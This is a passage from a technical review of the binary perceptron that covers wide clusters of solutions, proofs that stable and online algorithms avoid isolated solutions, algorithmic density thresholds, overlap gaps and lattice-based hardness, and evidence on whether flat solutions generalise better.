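The number of solutions no longer appears, so its fluctuations don't matter. Gong and Li showed that when k/N is small, Δ is at least a constant times √(k/N) for configurations k flips apart. The earlier comparison of exponents then completes the argument. Returning from a Poisson number of patterns to a fixed number M multiplies the bound by at most 3√M. This factor is about 210 for 5,000 patterns, and for large N it is negligible compared with the exponential terms.

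GPT-6 proposed combining a Poisson count with the FKG inequality while Gong and Li were extending an earlier proof that covered only the ordinary perceptron with normally distributed inputs. They then found that the argument applied to general constraints.

The fraction e^(−c√N) includes solutions with just one or two very close neighbours. The result is stronger for dense regions. Solutions with exponentially many others within δN flips make up an exponentially small fraction of the total, as the 2015 replica calculation had predicted.

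Such complete isolation is unusual. In random K-SAT, a fixed fraction of the variables appear in no clause, so every cluster contains exponentially many solutions. Isolation alone also does not make a problem hard. In some versions of random XORSAT, where each constraint fixes the parity of a few variables, all solutions are far apart, yet Gaussian elimination finds one quickly. For the perceptron, the theorem implies only that any non-isolated solution an algorithm finds is a very rare one.

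### Clusters of almost maximal diameter

In *Binary perceptron*, Abbe, Li and Sly (2021) proved that very wide clusters exist at low constraint densities. A cluster is a maximal set of solutions connected by single flips, and its diameter is the largest Hamming distance between two of its members. The symmetric perceptron has a cluster of diameter N, the largest possible. For any ε > 0, the ordinary perceptron has a cluster of diameter at least (1 − ε)N when the density is low enough. The paper also gives an algorithm that finds a solution in such a cluster in about N² steps.

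The proof applies only at extremely low densities. For the ordinary perceptron with zero margin, its constants require fewer than one pattern per 10,000 weights. For the symmetric perceptron with κ = 1, the limit is about three patterns per billion weights. Abbe and colleagues did not try to find the true limit. The 1998 algorithm by Kim and Roche that inspired theirs works up to a density of 0.005, according to Gong and colleagues. Li and Schoenbach (2026), in *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions*, report that a newer algorithm provably succeeds up to 0.327, but a proof that an algorithm finds solutions does not show how wide their clusters are.

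### The rounds of the multiscale majority algorithm

The algorithm divides the weights into blocks and sets one block per round. For the ordinary perceptron, after multiplying each pattern's inputs by its label, it works as follows:

1. Set the first block, which contains most of the weights, arbitrarily.
2. For each weight in the second block, add up the corresponding input over all the patterns and give the weight the sign of the total.
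3. Compute every pattern's weighted sum so far, and select a small group of patterns with the lowest sums. Set the next block by the same rule, using only this group.
4. Repeat with smaller groups and smaller blocks until all the weights have a value.

A weight that follows the majority of 101 patterns agrees with any given one of them about 54% of the time, so setting 10,000 weights this way adds about 800 to each pattern's sum, compared with random fluctuations of about 100. With only 11 patterns, the agreement rises to 62%, so 1,500 weights add about 370 to each of their sums, while the sums of all the other patterns change at random by about 39. Later rounds can therefore correct the few remaining failures with few weights and little damage to the patterns already satisfied.

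In the proof, the second block raises a typical sum by at least 10√N, and each later block raises the selected sums by about 2√N. The third block is used for fewer than one pattern in 500 billion, so the later rounds matter only in the limit of very large N. The number of rounds grows no faster than √(ln N). Each weight requires at most αN additions, so the running time is about N².

The symmetric version must avoid pushing sums past the opposite bound, so it selects the sums furthest from zero and moves them back by only about κ√N/2 per round. In the second block, it uses each pattern's inputs to set only as many weights as it needs to bring that pattern's sum to about zero.

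### Connecting the algorithm's outputs

To prove that the cluster exists, Abbe and colleagues connected different outputs of the algorithm through flips of single weights. If one weight in the first block flips, the algorithm may set several weights in the later blocks differently, so the old and new outputs need not be neighbours.

The chain between them first leaves v unchanged and converts the second block from its old setting to its new one, one weight at a time. Each change in the second block may alter the algorithm's choice for the third, so the chain converts the third block in the same way before it continues, and so on down to the last block. The weight in v flips only when all the later blocks have reached their new settings, so every step of the chain changes exactly one weight.

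Every weight in a partly converted block still comes from one of two majority calculations, so the block raises the sums nearly as well as a complete one. Abbe and colleagues showed that each configuration in the chain fails to be a solution with probability at most e^(−N^ε), for some small positive ε. With R rounds, the chain has at most about N^(R+1) configurations. R grows so slowly that this number is far smaller than e^(N^ε), so with high probability every configuration in the chain is a solution.

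Flipping all the weights of v one at a time extends the chain from the output for v to the output for −v. In the symmetric model, these two outputs are exact opposites, so the diameter is N. In the ordinary model, they differ in at least every weight of the first block, which contains more than (1 − ε)N weights.

The construction also gives a rough count of the solutions the algorithm can reach. Different settings of the first block always lead to different outputs, and almost every setting leads to a solution. At a density of 0.0001 and zero margin, the first block contains about 87% of the weights, so the algorithm can reach about 2^(0.87N) solutions. This is an exponentially small fraction of the total, which is close to 2^(0.9999N). Abbe and colleagues state that, when the density is low enough, their method could show that all outputs of such algorithms belong to one cluster.

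### Solutions with extra margin lie in clusters

A second theorem in the same paper concerns solutions that satisfy a stricter constraint than the problem requires, meaning a smaller κ in the symmetric perceptron or a larger margin in the ordinary one. At any density where such solutions exist, almost all of them lie in clusters with a diameter of at least dN, for some positive d.

The proof takes such a solution and recalculates its last dN weights with the late rounds of the majority algorithm. These weights contribute only about √(dN) to each sum, which is less than the slack of order √N when d is small enough. A chain of single flips connects the original solution to the recalculated one. The proof then flips dN of the other weights one at a time, recalculating the last dN weights after each flip, and so reaches a solution at least dN flips from the original.

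Abbe and colleagues illustrate the result with a mountain landscape in which a configuration is higher when its largest absolute weighted sum is smaller. The solutions are the parts of the mountains above a level set by κ. Most peaks only just reach that level and appear as isolated points. Higher peaks have a wider cross-section, and at a low enough level these cross-sections join into one wide, thin web.

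In the symmetric perceptron, clusters with a diameter proportional to N therefore exist at every density below capacity, because the capacity changes continuously with κ. For example, a problem with κ = 1 and a density of 1.75 is at 96% of its capacity, and solutions that meet the stricter bound κ = 0.985 still exist at this density. With 10,000 weights, the original problem has about e^251 solutions. About e^63 of them meet the stricter bound, and almost all of those lie in clusters of the kind the theorem describes.

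For the ordinary perceptron, the corresponding statement depends on the assumption that every margin has a definite capacity and that this capacity does not drop suddenly when the required margin rises slightly. The proof that the capacity is 0.833 does not establish this, because it covers only a margin of zero.

The theorem agrees with the 2023 replica calculation, which found exponentially many solutions around any reference solution with extra margin. However, the theorem guarantees a path of single flips, which local entropy does not. A large diameter does not by itself make a region dense, because a path of length dN needs only dN + 1 solutions.

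### Why the existence of a cluster does not make search easy

Near capacity, the proof guarantees only extremely narrow clusters. In the example with a density of 1.75, its constants limit d to at most about one in 80 million. The true diameter may be much larger, but counting pairs of solutions gives an upper limit. At this density, the expected number of pairs that differ in 0.2% to 8% of the weights tends to zero. A chain of single flips cannot skip this range, so no cluster can be wider than 0.2% of the weights.

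This missing range of distances is an overlap gap. Gamarnik's survey *The Overlap Gap Property* (2021) notes that the symmetric perceptron has such a gap from some density strictly below capacity. Overlap gaps rule out stable algorithms, so clusters with a diameter proportional to N exist at densities where at least these algorithms fail. The existence of such a cluster therefore cannot mark the point where search becomes easy.

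A cluster of almost maximal diameter is a better candidate, because overlap gaps exclude it near capacity and a fast algorithm reaches it at low density. In Barbier's non-rigorous calculation for κ = 1, long connected paths vanish at a density of 0.98, which suggests where such clusters might end. Abbe and colleagues leave open whether these wide clusters disappear at the density where efficient algorithms stop finding solutions. They also ask whether there is only one such cluster, and whether the largest diameter shrinks gradually or drops suddenly as the density rises.

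## Proofs about which solutions algorithms can find

Wide clusters could exist without algorithms depending on them, because an algorithm might be able to find isolated solutions. In 2026, Gong and colleagues largely ruled this out for stable algorithms (April), and Li and Schoenbach did so for online algorithms (November). Other proofs have raised the density at which a fast algorithm is certain to work from 0.005 to 0.327 patterns per weight, which is still less than half of what solvers reach in experiments.

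### Stable algorithms and isolated solutions

To define stability, Gong and colleagues resample the patterns slightly, adding noise of size √η in the same way as El Alaoui and Gamarnik. They run the algorithm on the old and new patterns with the same internal random choices, and call it stable if the two outputs almost always differ in only a vanishing fraction of the weights. The small parameter η may shrink as the number of weights, N, grows, but more slowly than (ln N)/N.

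Here, a solution is isolated if no other solution lies within ιN flips of it, where ι is any fixed fraction. For ±1 outputs, the algorithm only has to return a point whose distance from the solution is at most 1/36 of the isolation distance. If the nearest other solution is 3,600 flips away, the output may have 100 wrong weights.

Gong and colleagues proved two results for the ordinary binary perceptron at every density and margin. First, a stable algorithm finds an isolated solution with probability at most (3√17 − 9)/4, or about 0.842, when N is large. Second, if a stable algorithm finds a solution with probability approaching 1, the probability that this solution is isolated approaches 0.

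The second result matters more for the dense-region account because good solvers succeed almost every time below their limiting density. But the bound on isolated solutions shrinks no faster than the fourth root of the failure rate, so it is useful mainly for algorithms whose failures become extremely rare.

### Why there cannot reliably be exactly one solution nearby

The proof of the 0.842 bound supposes that a stable algorithm often finds isolated solutions and derives a contradiction:

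1. Every single flip of an isolated solution violates some pattern, so at least one weighted sum must lie very close to the limit. With a million weights and half a million patterns, that sum is within about 0.015√N of it. Resampling with η = 0.01 shifts each sum by about 0.1√N, so the old solution survives with a probability of at most roughly one half. The same bound holds for every configuration near it, because each of those already violates a pattern.
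2. Consider a small ball around the algorithm's old output. The new output is still close to the old one, so if the algorithm succeeds again, the ball contains a solution to the new problem. If that solution is isolated, the ball contains no other. Let S be the probability that the ball contains exactly one new solution.
3. No single configuration accounts for much more than half of this probability. One can therefore divide the ball into two parts so that each holds the single solution with probability at least S/3. The product of the two probabilities is then at least 2S²/9.
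4. Configurations in the ball are very similar, so if one satisfies the new patterns, another is more likely to satisfy them too. By Pitt's inequality, which concerns positively correlated normal variables, both parts contain a solution with probability at least 2S²/9.
5. In that case the ball contains at least two solutions, which happens with probability at most 1 − S. Hence 2S²/9 ≤ 1 − S, and S is at most 0.842.

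If S were 0.9, for example, step 4 would give two or more solutions at least 18% of the time, but that event can happen at most 10% of the time. The second theorem applies the same inequality to the event that each part is empty. If the algorithm often found isolated solutions, the whole ball would be empty too often for an algorithm that almost never fails.

Gong and colleagues would like to replace 0.842 with a vanishing probability, but they expect this to require new ideas. They suggest that the number of new solutions in the ball should behave roughly like a Poisson variable, which can equal 1 with probability up to 1/e, or 37%. This would still allow a moderate success rate. Running an algorithm repeatedly would not obviously turn a moderate rate into a high one because, as Li and Schoenbach point out, there is no evident fast way to check which run found an isolated solution.

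In the symmetric perceptron, each pattern's sum has both an upper and a lower bound, and step 4 works only if the ball is small enough that just one of them matters for each pattern. The theorem for that model therefore covers isolation only up to about √N/(ln N)² flips and requires correspondingly finer stability.

### Which solvers are known to be stable

Gong and colleagues cite a proof that Kim and Roche's 1998 majority algorithm is stable. It also succeeds with high probability at low density, so its solutions are almost never isolated. They expect the same of the multiscale version by Abbe and colleagues and of several algorithms from discrepancy theory, but have not proved it.

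Algorithms whose outputs are polynomials in the inputs are also stable if their degree is much smaller than N/ln N. According to a widely used conjecture, if polynomials of a given degree fail to solve a problem, solving it takes time that grows exponentially with that degree. If the conjecture holds here, reliably finding an isolated solution takes nearly as long as an exhaustive search.

Gong and colleagues do not list any solver based on belief propagation (BP) as stable. The closest case is approximate message passing with a fixed number of rounds and smooth updates. *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* (Huang, Sellke and Sun, 2026) studies *Lipschitz* algorithms, a class that includes this method. Moving the input of such an algorithm by some distance moves its output by at most L times that distance, where L does not grow with N. The paper's bound on how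 quickly the outputs for two related inputs diverge implies that resampling changes at most a fraction of about L²η/4 of the weights, so these algorithms are stable in Gong and colleagues' sense.

Reinforced BP, as researchers normally run it, does not fit this description, so these proofs do not cover it. It runs until the messages settle, and the reinforcement multiplies the weights' fields by a factor that grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. Small differences in the input could therefore grow large, although this does not show that reinforced BP is unstable. The evidence that it avoids isolated solutions still comes from experiments and from its similarity to focusing BP.

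### Online algorithms

An online algorithm, in the sense used by Li and Schoenbach, sets the weights in order. It chooses weight i using only the first i inputs of every pattern, and can't change it afterwards. SBPI is not online in this sense, because it processes one whole pattern at a time and keeps revising all the weights.

Li and Schoenbach proved that, at every density and margin, the probability that any given online algorithm returns an isolated solution tends to zero as the number of weights N grows, even if the algorithm has unlimited time and memory. The theorem also holds for the symmetric perceptron and many other constraints. It requires far less isolation than the result for stable algorithms. A solution counts as isolated if no other solution lies within a distance that grows slightly faster than (ln N)⁴. This distance is a tiny fraction of N in the limit, but for 10,000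 weights (ln N)⁴ is about 7,200, so the theorem concerns very large problems.

The proof uses the last r weights, where r is smaller than the isolation distance. Once the other weights are fixed, at most one setting of these r can complete an isolated solution, since two such solutions would be closer than the isolation distance. The algorithm must therefore get every remaining sign right.

The inputs for the last r weights are statistically interchangeable. An algorithm that would probably give the next weight its correct sign would therefore do equally well if any of the other r − 1 sets of inputs came next. The probabilities of making the first fatal error at each stage add up to at most 1, so at some stage that probability is much smaller than 1/r. From that stage on, a successful algorithm almost always chooses the same signs as a single fixed rule applied to each set of inputs separately.

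Under a fixed rule, the contributions of the last r weights are independent, and their total is approximately normal. The completion is unique only if the total satisfies every pattern and flipping any one sign would violate at least one. When the total is scaled to have a typical size of 1, it must therefore lie within about √((ln N)/r) of the limit for at least one pattern. A normal vector is rarely that close to a limit, and the error in the normal approximation is also small once r is much larger than (ln N)⁴.

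The two theorems support one claim of the dense-region account, that successful algorithms avoid isolated solutions. They do not show that algorithms end up in dense regions, because a solution with a single close neighbour is not isolated but has almost no local entropy. They also leave open whether some fast algorithm that is neither stable nor online could find isolated solutions.

### Densities at which a fast algorithm provably works

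Kim and Roche's limit of 0.005 remained the record at zero margin until Li, Schramm and Zhou (2025) reached 0.1 in *Discrepancy Algorithms for the Binary Perceptron*. They used methods from discrepancy theory, which studies how to choose signs for a set of vectors so that no coordinate of their signed sum is large.

Their algorithm first lets each weight take any value between −1 and +1. Linear programming then finds the setting furthest in a random direction among those that satisfy all patterns by a small margin. This setting is a corner of the allowed region, where at least N of the constraints are tight. At most αN of these can come from patterns, so at least (1 − α)N weights have already reached −1 or +1, which is 90% of them at a density of 0.1. The algorithm then moves the remaining weights in small random steps, fixing each one when it reaches −1 or +1 and avoiding directions that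 would violate a pattern.

In *The Exact Online Threshold for the Asymmetric Binary Perceptron*, Jo and Lee (2026) more than tripled this density. Their online algorithm succeeds with high probability at every density below 0.32747 and takes a number of steps proportional to the number of inputs. Li and Schoenbach's theorem applies to this algorithm, so the solutions it finds are almost never isolated. Jo and Lee also proved that no online algorithm can succeed reliably above 0.36664, however much computation it uses.

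The best early solvers reach a density of about 0.75, or 90% of capacity, while the best proved density is 0.327, or 39%. Part of this difference comes from the online restriction, since BP uses all the inputs at once and can revise every weight. Nobody has proved that an efficient algorithm works at any density between these two, although solvers routinely find solutions there.

### The control problem behind the online threshold

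Jo and Lee follow the weighted sum of one pattern while the algorithm sets the weights. Divided by √N, the sum starts at zero and changes by about 1/√N with each weight. For large N, this scaled sum would behave like Brownian motion over one unit of time if the signs were random, and well-chosen signs add an upward drift.

The push is limited because each sign affects all αN patterns at once. One sign can at most align the new inputs with a chosen direction in the space of patterns, for an average gain of √(2/(πN)) in that direction. The mean squared push over all the patterns is therefore at most 2/(πα) at any time.

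Let B be Brownian motion and uₜ the push at time t, which may depend only on what has happened so far. The problem is to find the smallest budget E such that some choice of pushes satisfies

B₁ + ∫₀¹ uₜ dt ≥ κ with certainty, and the mean of uₜ² is at most E at every time t,

where κ is the required margin. The exact online threshold is then 2/(πE).

If one knew in advance where the random motion would end, one could push only the half of the patterns that would finish below zero, and at zero margin a mean squared push of 1/2 would be enough. Without that knowledge, one has to guard against patterns falling below zero late. Jo and Lee showed by computer-assisted proof that the mean squared push then required, E, lies between 1.736 and 1.944. The available budget is 2.12 at a density of 0.3, which is enough, but only 1.59 at a density of 0.4, which is too little.

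The algorithm uses these pushes to set the sign of each weight. For each weight, it computes the required push for every pattern and checks whether the new inputs point that way. The weight becomes +1 if they do and −1 if they point the other way, unless they point the other way by more than a limit that depends on the required strength of the push.

Following the pushes brings a typical pattern above zero, but a solution must satisfy all αN patterns. The algorithm therefore reserves a short final block of weights and uses it to push each remaining pattern by its own shortfall while keeping the new random fluctuations small.

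The gap between the constraint densities at which solutions exist and those at which an algorithm can find them depends strongly on the required margin κ. For large positive κ, the online threshold and the capacity are both close to 2/(πκ²). Fast algorithms then find solutions almost up to capacity, even though typical solutions are isolated at every margin and density, so isolation alone does not determine where search fails. For large negative κ, the capacity exceeds the online threshold by a factor of order κ².

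### An exact limit for Lipschitz algorithms

Huang and colleagues removed the online restriction and studied Lipschitz algorithms that see all the inputs. They described each algorithm by the distribution of the weighted sums it produces, and proved exactly which distributions are possible. For large N, this determines the best average score such algorithms can achieve when each pattern's score is a continuous, bounded function of its weighted sum.

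The answer is again a control problem, but with two random processes. One follows the weighted sum of a random pattern, and the other follows a random weight as it moves from 0 to a final value of −1 or +1. In the symmetric version, the first process is

X(t) = ∫₀ᵗ σₛ dBₛ,

where σ = 1 gives the ordinary random outcome. The algorithm can change σ to shape the distribution, but the mean of (σ − 1)² can never exceed w̄²/α. Here w̄ is the average rate at which the weights respond to new randomness. The mean squared rate must equal 1, so w̄ is largest when all the weights respond equally. But the weights have to finish at exactly −1 or +1, which forces their rates to differ and reduces the budget.

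The proof that no Lipschitz algorithm does better builds on earlier work about trees of solutions. When an algorithm runs on many problems that share part of their randomness, its outputs form a tree in which the distance between two outputs depends only on where their branches separate. Huang and colleagues propose dense trees of this kind as a precise definition of the rare dense clusters in the physics account. Their theorem connects such structures more closely to the success of algorithms than the results on isolated solutions do.

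It does not yet give a density for the ordinary perceptron at zero margin, because a small fraction of patterns can fail even when the average score is nearly perfect, and because someone would still have to solve the control problem numerically. Li and Schoenbach expect the resulting algorithm to work at higher densities than Jo and Lee's.

### The overlap gap property

Most proofs that a class of algorithms fails use the overlap gap property, which in its simplest form means that no two solutions have an overlap within a certain range. Suppose that overlaps between 0.6 and 0.8 never occur, even between solutions to two closely related problems. Take two identical problems and gradually resample the patterns of one until the two are unrelated. A stable algorithm's outputs on the two problems start with an overlap of 1 and end with an overlap near 0. The outputs change only slightly at each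 step, so at some point their overlap must lie between 0.6 and 0.8, which means that at least one of them is not a solution.

A stronger version requires that no group of m solutions has all its pairwise overlaps in the range. Larger groups are harder to fit into the range, so this version holds at lower densities and rules out more. Benedetti and colleagues note that it resembles the calculation of local entropy, where m corresponds to the power y that favours dense regions and the overlap corresponds to the distance from the reference. This helps explain why the two approaches predict similar densities.

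The clearest results concern the symmetric perceptron with a very small bound κ. According to Benedetti and colleagues, its capacity is about 1/log₂(1/κ), and an overlap gap, which makes stable algorithms fail, appears at a density of order κ² log₂(1/κ). The best algorithm known, by Bansal and Spencer, works up to a density of order κ². For κ = 0.01, ignoring constant factors, solutions exist up to a density of 0.15, stable algorithms fail above 0.0007, and the known algorithm works up to 0.0001.

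For the ordinary perceptron, Li and colleagues proved that an overlap gap exists when the margin κ is very negative. The gap appears at a density only about (ln |κ|)² times the highest density their algorithm can reach. At zero margin, the available value is an upper bound of about 0.784, calculated in the study of noisy solutions.

An overlap gap does not make a problem hard for every algorithm. XORSAT can have one and is still easy to solve. Researchers used to regard such algebraic problems as exceptions, but *Binary perceptron computational gap* (Stojnic, 2025) cites a proof that the shortest-path problem, which standard methods solve quickly without special algebra, also has an overlap gap. An algorithm that succeeds despite the gap cannot be stable, so a slight change in the input must sometimes change its answer completely.

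In the square wave perceptron, fast switching creates an overlap gap at almost every density, so stable algorithms must fail even though solutions exist. The dense-region account predicts the same failure, but it is not known whether other fast algorithms also fail. Benedetti and colleagues also found that when a teacher supplies the labels, the number of patterns message passing needs to recover the teacher grows without limit as switching gets faster. They suggest using the model to test solvers and possibly as a basis for cryptography.

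### Hardness from lattice problems

A different kind of argument covers every polynomial-time algorithm but depends on an unproved assumption about lattices. A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of some given vectors. Finding its shortest nonzero vector, even approximately, appears to be very hard in high dimensions.

Benedetti and colleagues report a proof that connects the symmetric perceptron to the problem of approximating the shortest vector in a lattice. If that problem is hard in the worst case, then no polynomial-time algorithm can improve on Bansal and Spencer's density by more than a power of log(1/κ) when κ is small. An algorithm that did so on random perceptrons would also give a fast way to approximate the shortest vector in any lattice.

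This result agrees with the overlap gap result and removes the restriction to stable algorithms. The gap is therefore more likely to be a real barrier in this model, rather than another case like shortest paths. But the result gives only how fast the limit shrinks with κ, and it does not apply to the ordinary perceptron at zero margin.

### Estimates of the density where search fails

Stojnic estimated the limit for the ordinary perceptron by applying random duality theory, the method he also used to calculate local entropy, to the question of whether solutions exist. The second level of refinement gives the correct capacity, 0.8331. Further refinement would normally leave a correct value unchanged, but here it lowered the value to about 0.7764 by the fifth level, where successive levels differed by only about 0.001.

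From the third level on, one set of parameters in the calculation no longer decreases in the usual order. Stojnic interprets this as a sign that the equations now describe the limit of efficient algorithms instead of the capacity. He saw a similar change in the negative Hopfield model, where practical algorithms come close to the predicted value. The interpretation is a conjecture, because the derivation does not refer to algorithms or running time.

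The table compares the densities for the ordinary perceptron at zero margin.

| Density | What happens there | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | Kim and Roche's algorithm works below this | Proof |
| 0.1 | The algorithm of Li and colleagues works up to this | Proof |
| 0.327 | The algorithm of Jo and Lee works below this | Proof |
| 0.367 | Online algorithms fail above this | Proof |
| 0.75 | The best early solvers stop finding solutions | Experiments |
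| 0.77–0.78 | The local entropy curve changes shape | Calculation |
| 0.776 | Stojnic's estimate of the algorithmic limit | Conjecture |
| 0.784 | Upper bound on where an overlap gap appears | Calculation |
| 0.833 | Solutions cease to exist | Proof |

The values from 0.75 to 0.784 are close together, which makes a limit in that range plausible. But they are not independent evidence for it, because the local entropy and overlap gap calculations both count groups of nearby solutions, and Stojnic's estimate uses the same theory as one of the local entropy calculations. The experimental value is only a lower bound on what a better algorithm might achieve.

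None of these results establishes the density at which all efficient search fails. An unconditional proof that it fails below capacity is unlikely soon, because it would also prove that P does not equal NP. Checking whether a configuration satisfies all the patterns takes polynomial time, so if P equalled NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could find a solution whenever one exists, up to the capacity of 0.833. A proof of failure below capacity must therefore either restrict the class of algorithms or assume that some other problem is hard, as the lattice argument does.

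## Evidence on whether flat solutions generalise better

The proofs about algorithms concern which solutions a search can reach, not how well those solutions classify new patterns. Performance on new patterns cannot be tested with random labels, so the evidence comes from perceptrons that learn from a teacher and from networks trained on images. Solutions in dense regions usually make fewer errors than typical solutions. But they also tend to have large margins and to lie near the average of all solutions, and in the perceptron, lying near the average is enough to explain the lower error.

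### Measuring error against a teacher

In the teacher-student setting, a student with weights w and a teacher with weights t disagree on a new random pattern with probability

error = (1/π) arccos R, where R = w·t/N

is their overlap. The formula follows from geometry. The two weight vectors form an angle θ whose cosine is R. They give different answers when the plane perpendicular to the new pattern passes between them, which has probability θ/π for a pattern in a random direction.

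For example, a student that shares 95% of the teacher's weights has an overlap of 0.9 and an error of 14.4%. A student that shares 99.5% still has an error of 4.5%.

The teacher is itself a solution, and it generalises perfectly. The replica calculation predicts that it is as isolated as a typical solution, so a solution can generalise well without having others nearby. The claim about dense regions is therefore that a student without access to the teacher's weights should do better, on average, with a solution from a dense region than with one drawn at random.

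### The 2015 comparison

In their first 2015 paper, Baldassi and colleagues calculated the errors of several kinds of solution. They compared them with the errors of solutions that the simple rule SBPI found for problems with 10,001 weights, using 100 samples for each constraint density. From the highest error to the lowest, the order was:

1. typical solutions
2. reference solutions with the most neighbours at a distance of 0.025, and the SBPI solutions, which had almost the same error
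3. reference solutions chosen in the same way at a much larger distance, where the count includes most of the solutions to the problem
4. a vote among all solutions

The calculation does not involve any algorithm, yet SBPI's results agree with it. This agreement supports the view that SBPI finds solutions in dense regions and that these generalise better than typical solutions.

The third entry in the list suggests a different reason for the lower error. The best references were those closest to the bulk of the solutions. The error fell steadily as the distance increased, and levelled off once the count reached the entropy of the whole problem. If a high density of nearby solutions were the reason, the references chosen at a distance of 0.025 should have had the lowest error.

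### What the Bayesian argument assumes

If every configuration is equally likely to be the teacher before training, every solution is equally likely to be the teacher afterwards. A vote among all solutions then gives the lowest expected error of any method. For large N, this vote gives the same answers as a single perceptron whose weights are the averages over all solutions. Belief propagation estimates these averages, which are called magnetisations.

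The average of many solutions does better than its members because averaging cancels the parts in which they differ. Suppose that two typical solutions have an overlap of 0.5. The teacher is statistically like any other solution, so its overlap with each of them is also 0.5, and each has an error of one third. Averaging leaves the inner product with the teacher at 0.5N but shortens the weight vector from √N to √(0.5N). The cosine of the angle to the teacher therefore rises to 0.5/√0.5, or about 0.71, and the error drops to one quarter.

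The averaged weights are fractions, so a perceptron with binary weights can only approximate them. The argument for dense regions is that a solution in the middle of one approximates them well, because it is a compromise between the many solutions around it.

This argument assumes that the teacher belongs to the same family as the student and that all the teacher's configurations are equally likely. It also assumes that the middle of the dense region lies close to the average of all solutions. The region contains far too few solutions to affect that average, so their number cannot guarantee that the two are close.

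The Bayesian reasoning also gives an exact criterion. Let w̄ be the average of all solutions and s any student that the training data produced. Since the teacher could be any solution with equal probability, the expected overlap between s and the teacher is s·w̄/N. If s has nearly the same overlap with most solutions, as replica symmetry implies, its error is

(1/π) arccos(s·w̄/N).

In the example, a typical solution has s·w̄/N = 0.5. A student with a value of 0.6 has an error of 29.5%. The number of solutions near s does not appear in the formula, so an isolated student and one in a dense region have the same expected error if they are equally close to the average. In this model, a dense region can improve generalisation only if it is centrally located. This also explains the order of the errors in the 2015 calculation.

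The binary student closest to the average may not be a solution. Each of its weights has the sign of the corresponding magnetisation, which maximises s·w̄, but such a configuration generally misclassifies some training patterns.

### Students with many more weights than the teacher

Baldassi, Lauditi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning through atypical "phase transitions" in overparameterized neural networks*, studied a case in which the first assumption fails. Each pattern consists of D hidden numbers, and a teacher with D binary weights labels it. The student receives only N signs, each computed from a random mixture of the hidden numbers, and has to fit the labels with N binary weights. Increasing N gives the student more weights without changing the task. The setting imitates data such as images, which have many more pixels than independent sources of variation.

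The replica calculation predicts that typical solutions remain isolated no matter how many weights the student has. Their error falls as N grows, but the average of all solutions has a lower error at every N.

To test this, Baldassi and colleagues used 201 hidden numbers and compared simulated annealing with focusing belief propagation (BP), SBPI and BinaryNet, the gradient-based method for binary networks. The error of the solutions that annealing found matched the calculated error of typical solutions. With 20 weights per pattern, the other three methods did much better than annealing. When the student had many more weights than necessary, the error of focusing BP was close to that of the average of all solutions.

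This is the clearest evidence that efficient solvers find solutions that generalise better than typical ones, because annealing found actual typical solutions to compare them with. Annealing could do this only because the problems were small, and it stopped finding solutions when the researchers increased all the sizes in proportion. The match between focusing BP and the average again suggests that a central position lowers the error.

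The teacher in this setting is not one of the student's configurations, so a vote in which all solutions count equally is no longer guaranteed to be best. The calculation shows that, once the student has enough weights, an average over only the solutions with some minimum margin has a lower error than this vote. With fewer weights, the best minimum margin is zero.

The same paper reports similar trends in larger networks with continuous weights. In a committee machine with nine units and 10,005 training patterns, focusing BP found flatter solutions than stochastic gradient descent and had a slightly lower error. In a network with five hidden layers, trained on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, the solutions became flatter and the test error fell as the researchers added weights. The second result is weaker evidence because adding weights changes many things besides flatness.

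### Tests on images

In the 2015 paper, Baldassi and colleagues also extended the rule CP+R to networks with several layers of binary units and tested it on MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. The smallest network that learned all the training images had a test error of 2.4%, and one with about ten million binary weights reached 1.25%. This showed that a simple rule without gradients could train a binary network that generalised well.

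These figures are weak evidence about flatness, because the paper did not compare them with the errors of isolated solutions. The larger network also had to meet a stricter training condition, in which the rule kept correcting it until the right class led the runner-up by a set amount. The two networks therefore differed in margin as well as size.

A random walk through the solutions of one of these networks is more informative. As the walk moved away from the solution that CP+R had found, the density of solutions fell and the test error rose. We would expect this if the algorithm had found a central point in a dense region. But the walk could also have lost some other advantage of the starting solution, such as a large margin.

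In their 2019 paper on wide flat minima, Baldassi and colleagues measured generalisation in a committee machine with nine units, trained to tell dresses from coats on 500 images from the Fashion-MNIST clothing dataset. They ran each method 50 times, and every run reached zero training error. They measured flatness by estimating the local entropy with belief propagation and by computing the largest curvature of a smoothed loss function around each solution.

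One of the methods, least-action learning, makes a change only when the output is wrong, adjusting the hidden unit that is easiest to correct. A second version ran 20 copies of this rule and pulled them towards their average. The coupled copies found much flatter solutions than the single copy. Across all the methods, flatter solutions tended to have lower test errors.

Comparing the two versions partly addresses the objection that each algorithm has its own bias, which might affect flatness and test error separately. Both versions use the same learning rule and differ only in the coupling. However, coupling pulls several copies towards their average, so it probably brings the result closer to the average of all solutions as well as making it flatter.

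Baldassi and colleagues then repeated the experiment after shuffling each pixel's values across the images, which removed the relations between pixels. The methods' solutions still differed in flatness in much the same way. Algorithms that favour flat regions therefore reach them even when there is little to learn, so a flat solution is not a sign that a network has found a rule in the data.

More recent evidence from binary networks is weak. The entropic sampler's gains in the 2025 experiments were small compared with the variation between runs, and on the COMPAS data set it did worse than Gibbs sampling with gradients. Mohanty and colleagues attribute the COMPAS result to overfitting.

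### Margin as a rival explanation

Solutions in dense regions tend to have large margins, so margin might explain both their flatness and their lower error. Many training methods reward margin directly. The most common loss function for classification, cross-entropy, gives a pattern the cost

(1/2γ) ln(1 + e^(−2γx)),

where x is the pattern's weighted sum divided by √N, with a positive sign if the answer is correct. The parameter γ sets how quickly the cost falls as the sum grows. At γ = 1, a correct pattern with x = 0.5 still costs 0.157, and one with x = 2 costs 0.009, so the loss favours sums well above zero. At γ = 5, the cost at x = 0.5 is only 0.0007, and the loss hardly distinguishes between correct patterns.

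For the binary perceptron with random labels, Baldassi and colleagues calculated what surrounds the configurations that minimise this loss. At a density of 0.4, with γ equal to 1 or 2, nearly all configurations at short distances from the minimisers were solutions. In the limit of infinite γ, the minimisers were isolated. At a density of 0.6, γ = 1 was too low and left a gap at short distances, but γ = 3 led to dense regions. An ordinary loss function can therefore favour dense regions through margin, without any term that counts solutions.

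Baldassi, Lauditi and colleagues (2021), in *Unveiling the structure of wide flat minima in neural networks*, examined how closely a solution's margin is related to the density of solutions around it. They ran focusing BP on ten problems with 2,001 weights and a constraint density of 0.5. The local entropy around its solutions was only slightly higher than the value calculated for typical maximum-margin solutions.

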